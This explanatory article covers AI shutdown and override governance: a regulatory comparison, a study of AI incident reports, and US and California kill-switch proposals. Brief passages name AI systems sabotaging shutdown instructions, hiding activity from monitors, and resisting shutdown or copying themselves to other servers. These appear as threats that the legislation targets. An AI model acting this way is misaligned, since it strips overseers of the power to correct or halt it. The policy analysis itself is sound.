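| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, but spread over several articles | The deployer, and the overseer through training |
| GDPR | Human intervention, for some automated decisions | Only that the decision is automated, and how | The person affected |
| US aviation law | Yes, under certification rules | Yes, with a procedure for failures | The FAA and pilots |
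| Directive 3000.09 | A way to deactivate functions | Yes, through the interface and training | Operators and commanders |

Aviation and defence officials can write more specific rules partly because they know who the overseer is. Pilots have licences, weapons operators have ranks, and both train before they use the system. Anyone in an office can start supervising an AI agent without a licence or training, which makes a duty to inform overseers harder to enforce there but also more useful.

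### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez asks four questions about stopping a system: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers) and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing).

His main example is a dispute in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had the technical means to stop the models, but it disagreed with the government about the evidence and about who should decide whether they were safe. Anthropic fully restored access on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

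To find out what happens more generally, Perez analysed about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and retained 1,213. In roughly 80% of them, or about 970, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, the missing element depended on the harm:

| Type of harm or system | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|
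| Informational, economic or societal harm, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores | Legal or institutional authority to stop it |
| Physical harm, and agentic systems | The technical capacity to stop it |

Stops were also more common among more autonomous systems. This doesn't contradict the table, which covers only incidents where no stop occurred. Stops may be more common for these systems because a crashed vehicle or a runaway robot is easy to notice, while a deepfake can circulate for weeks with nobody responsible for monitoring it.

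Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident under a protocol that Perez fixed in advance. They determined what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Fixing the protocol prevents a researcher from changing the questions to suit the answers, and using two models reduces the influence of one model's quirks.

But the models may share mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text. Two models that each miscoded 10% of incidents on a yes-or-no question would both be wrong on only about 1% if their errors were unrelated, but on 10% if they made the same errors. Comparing the models with each other would not reveal these shared errors, so finding them requires an outside comparison, such as coding by people.

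A journalist may also describe the harm but not how it ended, so "no stop" may only mean that the report didn't mention one. It is even harder to tell from a news story whether anyone *could* have stopped the system. The database leaves out most cases in which an overseer stopped a system before it did any damage, because there was nothing to report. The 80% is therefore the share of recorded harms in which the coders found no stop, not the failure rate of overrides. Many of those systems may have had no overseer at all.

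For the same reasons, the study can't show how often an override failed because the overseer didn't know about it. Its main finding classifies what overseers lacked as authority or technical capacity, which leaves no category for a manager who had both but had never heard of the override.

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards and when the system may run again. For instance, Korea's law on intelligent information services provides for an emergency shutdown only when a government agency requests it. He found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

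### Three American proposals for a kill switch

Since July 2026, American politicians have put forward several proposals to change that. None was law by late November.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The sponsor's draft of 13 July would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would require them to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely.

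The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding what it is doing from a monitor. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

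The draft requires a company that receives an order to notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. But this notice comes after the government has decided to act. The draft does not require the company to tell customers beforehand that a shutdown is possible, or to explain how to stop their own agents. The government would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which customers could read if they knew the standards existed.

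Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent on 16 September, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul thought an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and software that checks prescriptions, and he wanted a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would cause delay. As he described it, the bill would require a kill switch in advanced models and let developers decide when to use it. His description didn't cover who else would have to know about the switch.

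IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to shut down AI built into a company's business software. The answer matters because the developer is often not the one who notices the problem. If the finance manager sees the agent paying false invoices, she is better off with her own control, because a switch at the developer's headquarters helps her only if she can reach someone there who will use it.

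California has moved further than Congress, but it hasn't passed a shutdown law either. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. His executive order of 18 September 2026 doesn't itself require a kill switch, as CBS News explained in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models among the proposals they would consider.

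Governor Newsom released recommendations on AI safety on 18 November. His announcement, published in Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and that the state could use its power when a company refuses to act.

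The plan answers some of Perez's questions about authority and evidence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to issue an order. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but a developer could challenge it in court.

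Independent bodies would also test the shutdown procedures periodically, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, partly to check that a model can't resist them or copy itself to other servers. These tests would show whether the switch works, but not whether a customer's overseer knows how to stop her agent, and the governor's announcement proposes no duty to tell her how.

The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly once he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Legislators could borrow a provision from the 2020 aviation law, so that a company selling an agent able to act without approval would have to describe, in the material the agent's overseers use, what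 the agent can do by itself and how to stop it when it goes wrong.
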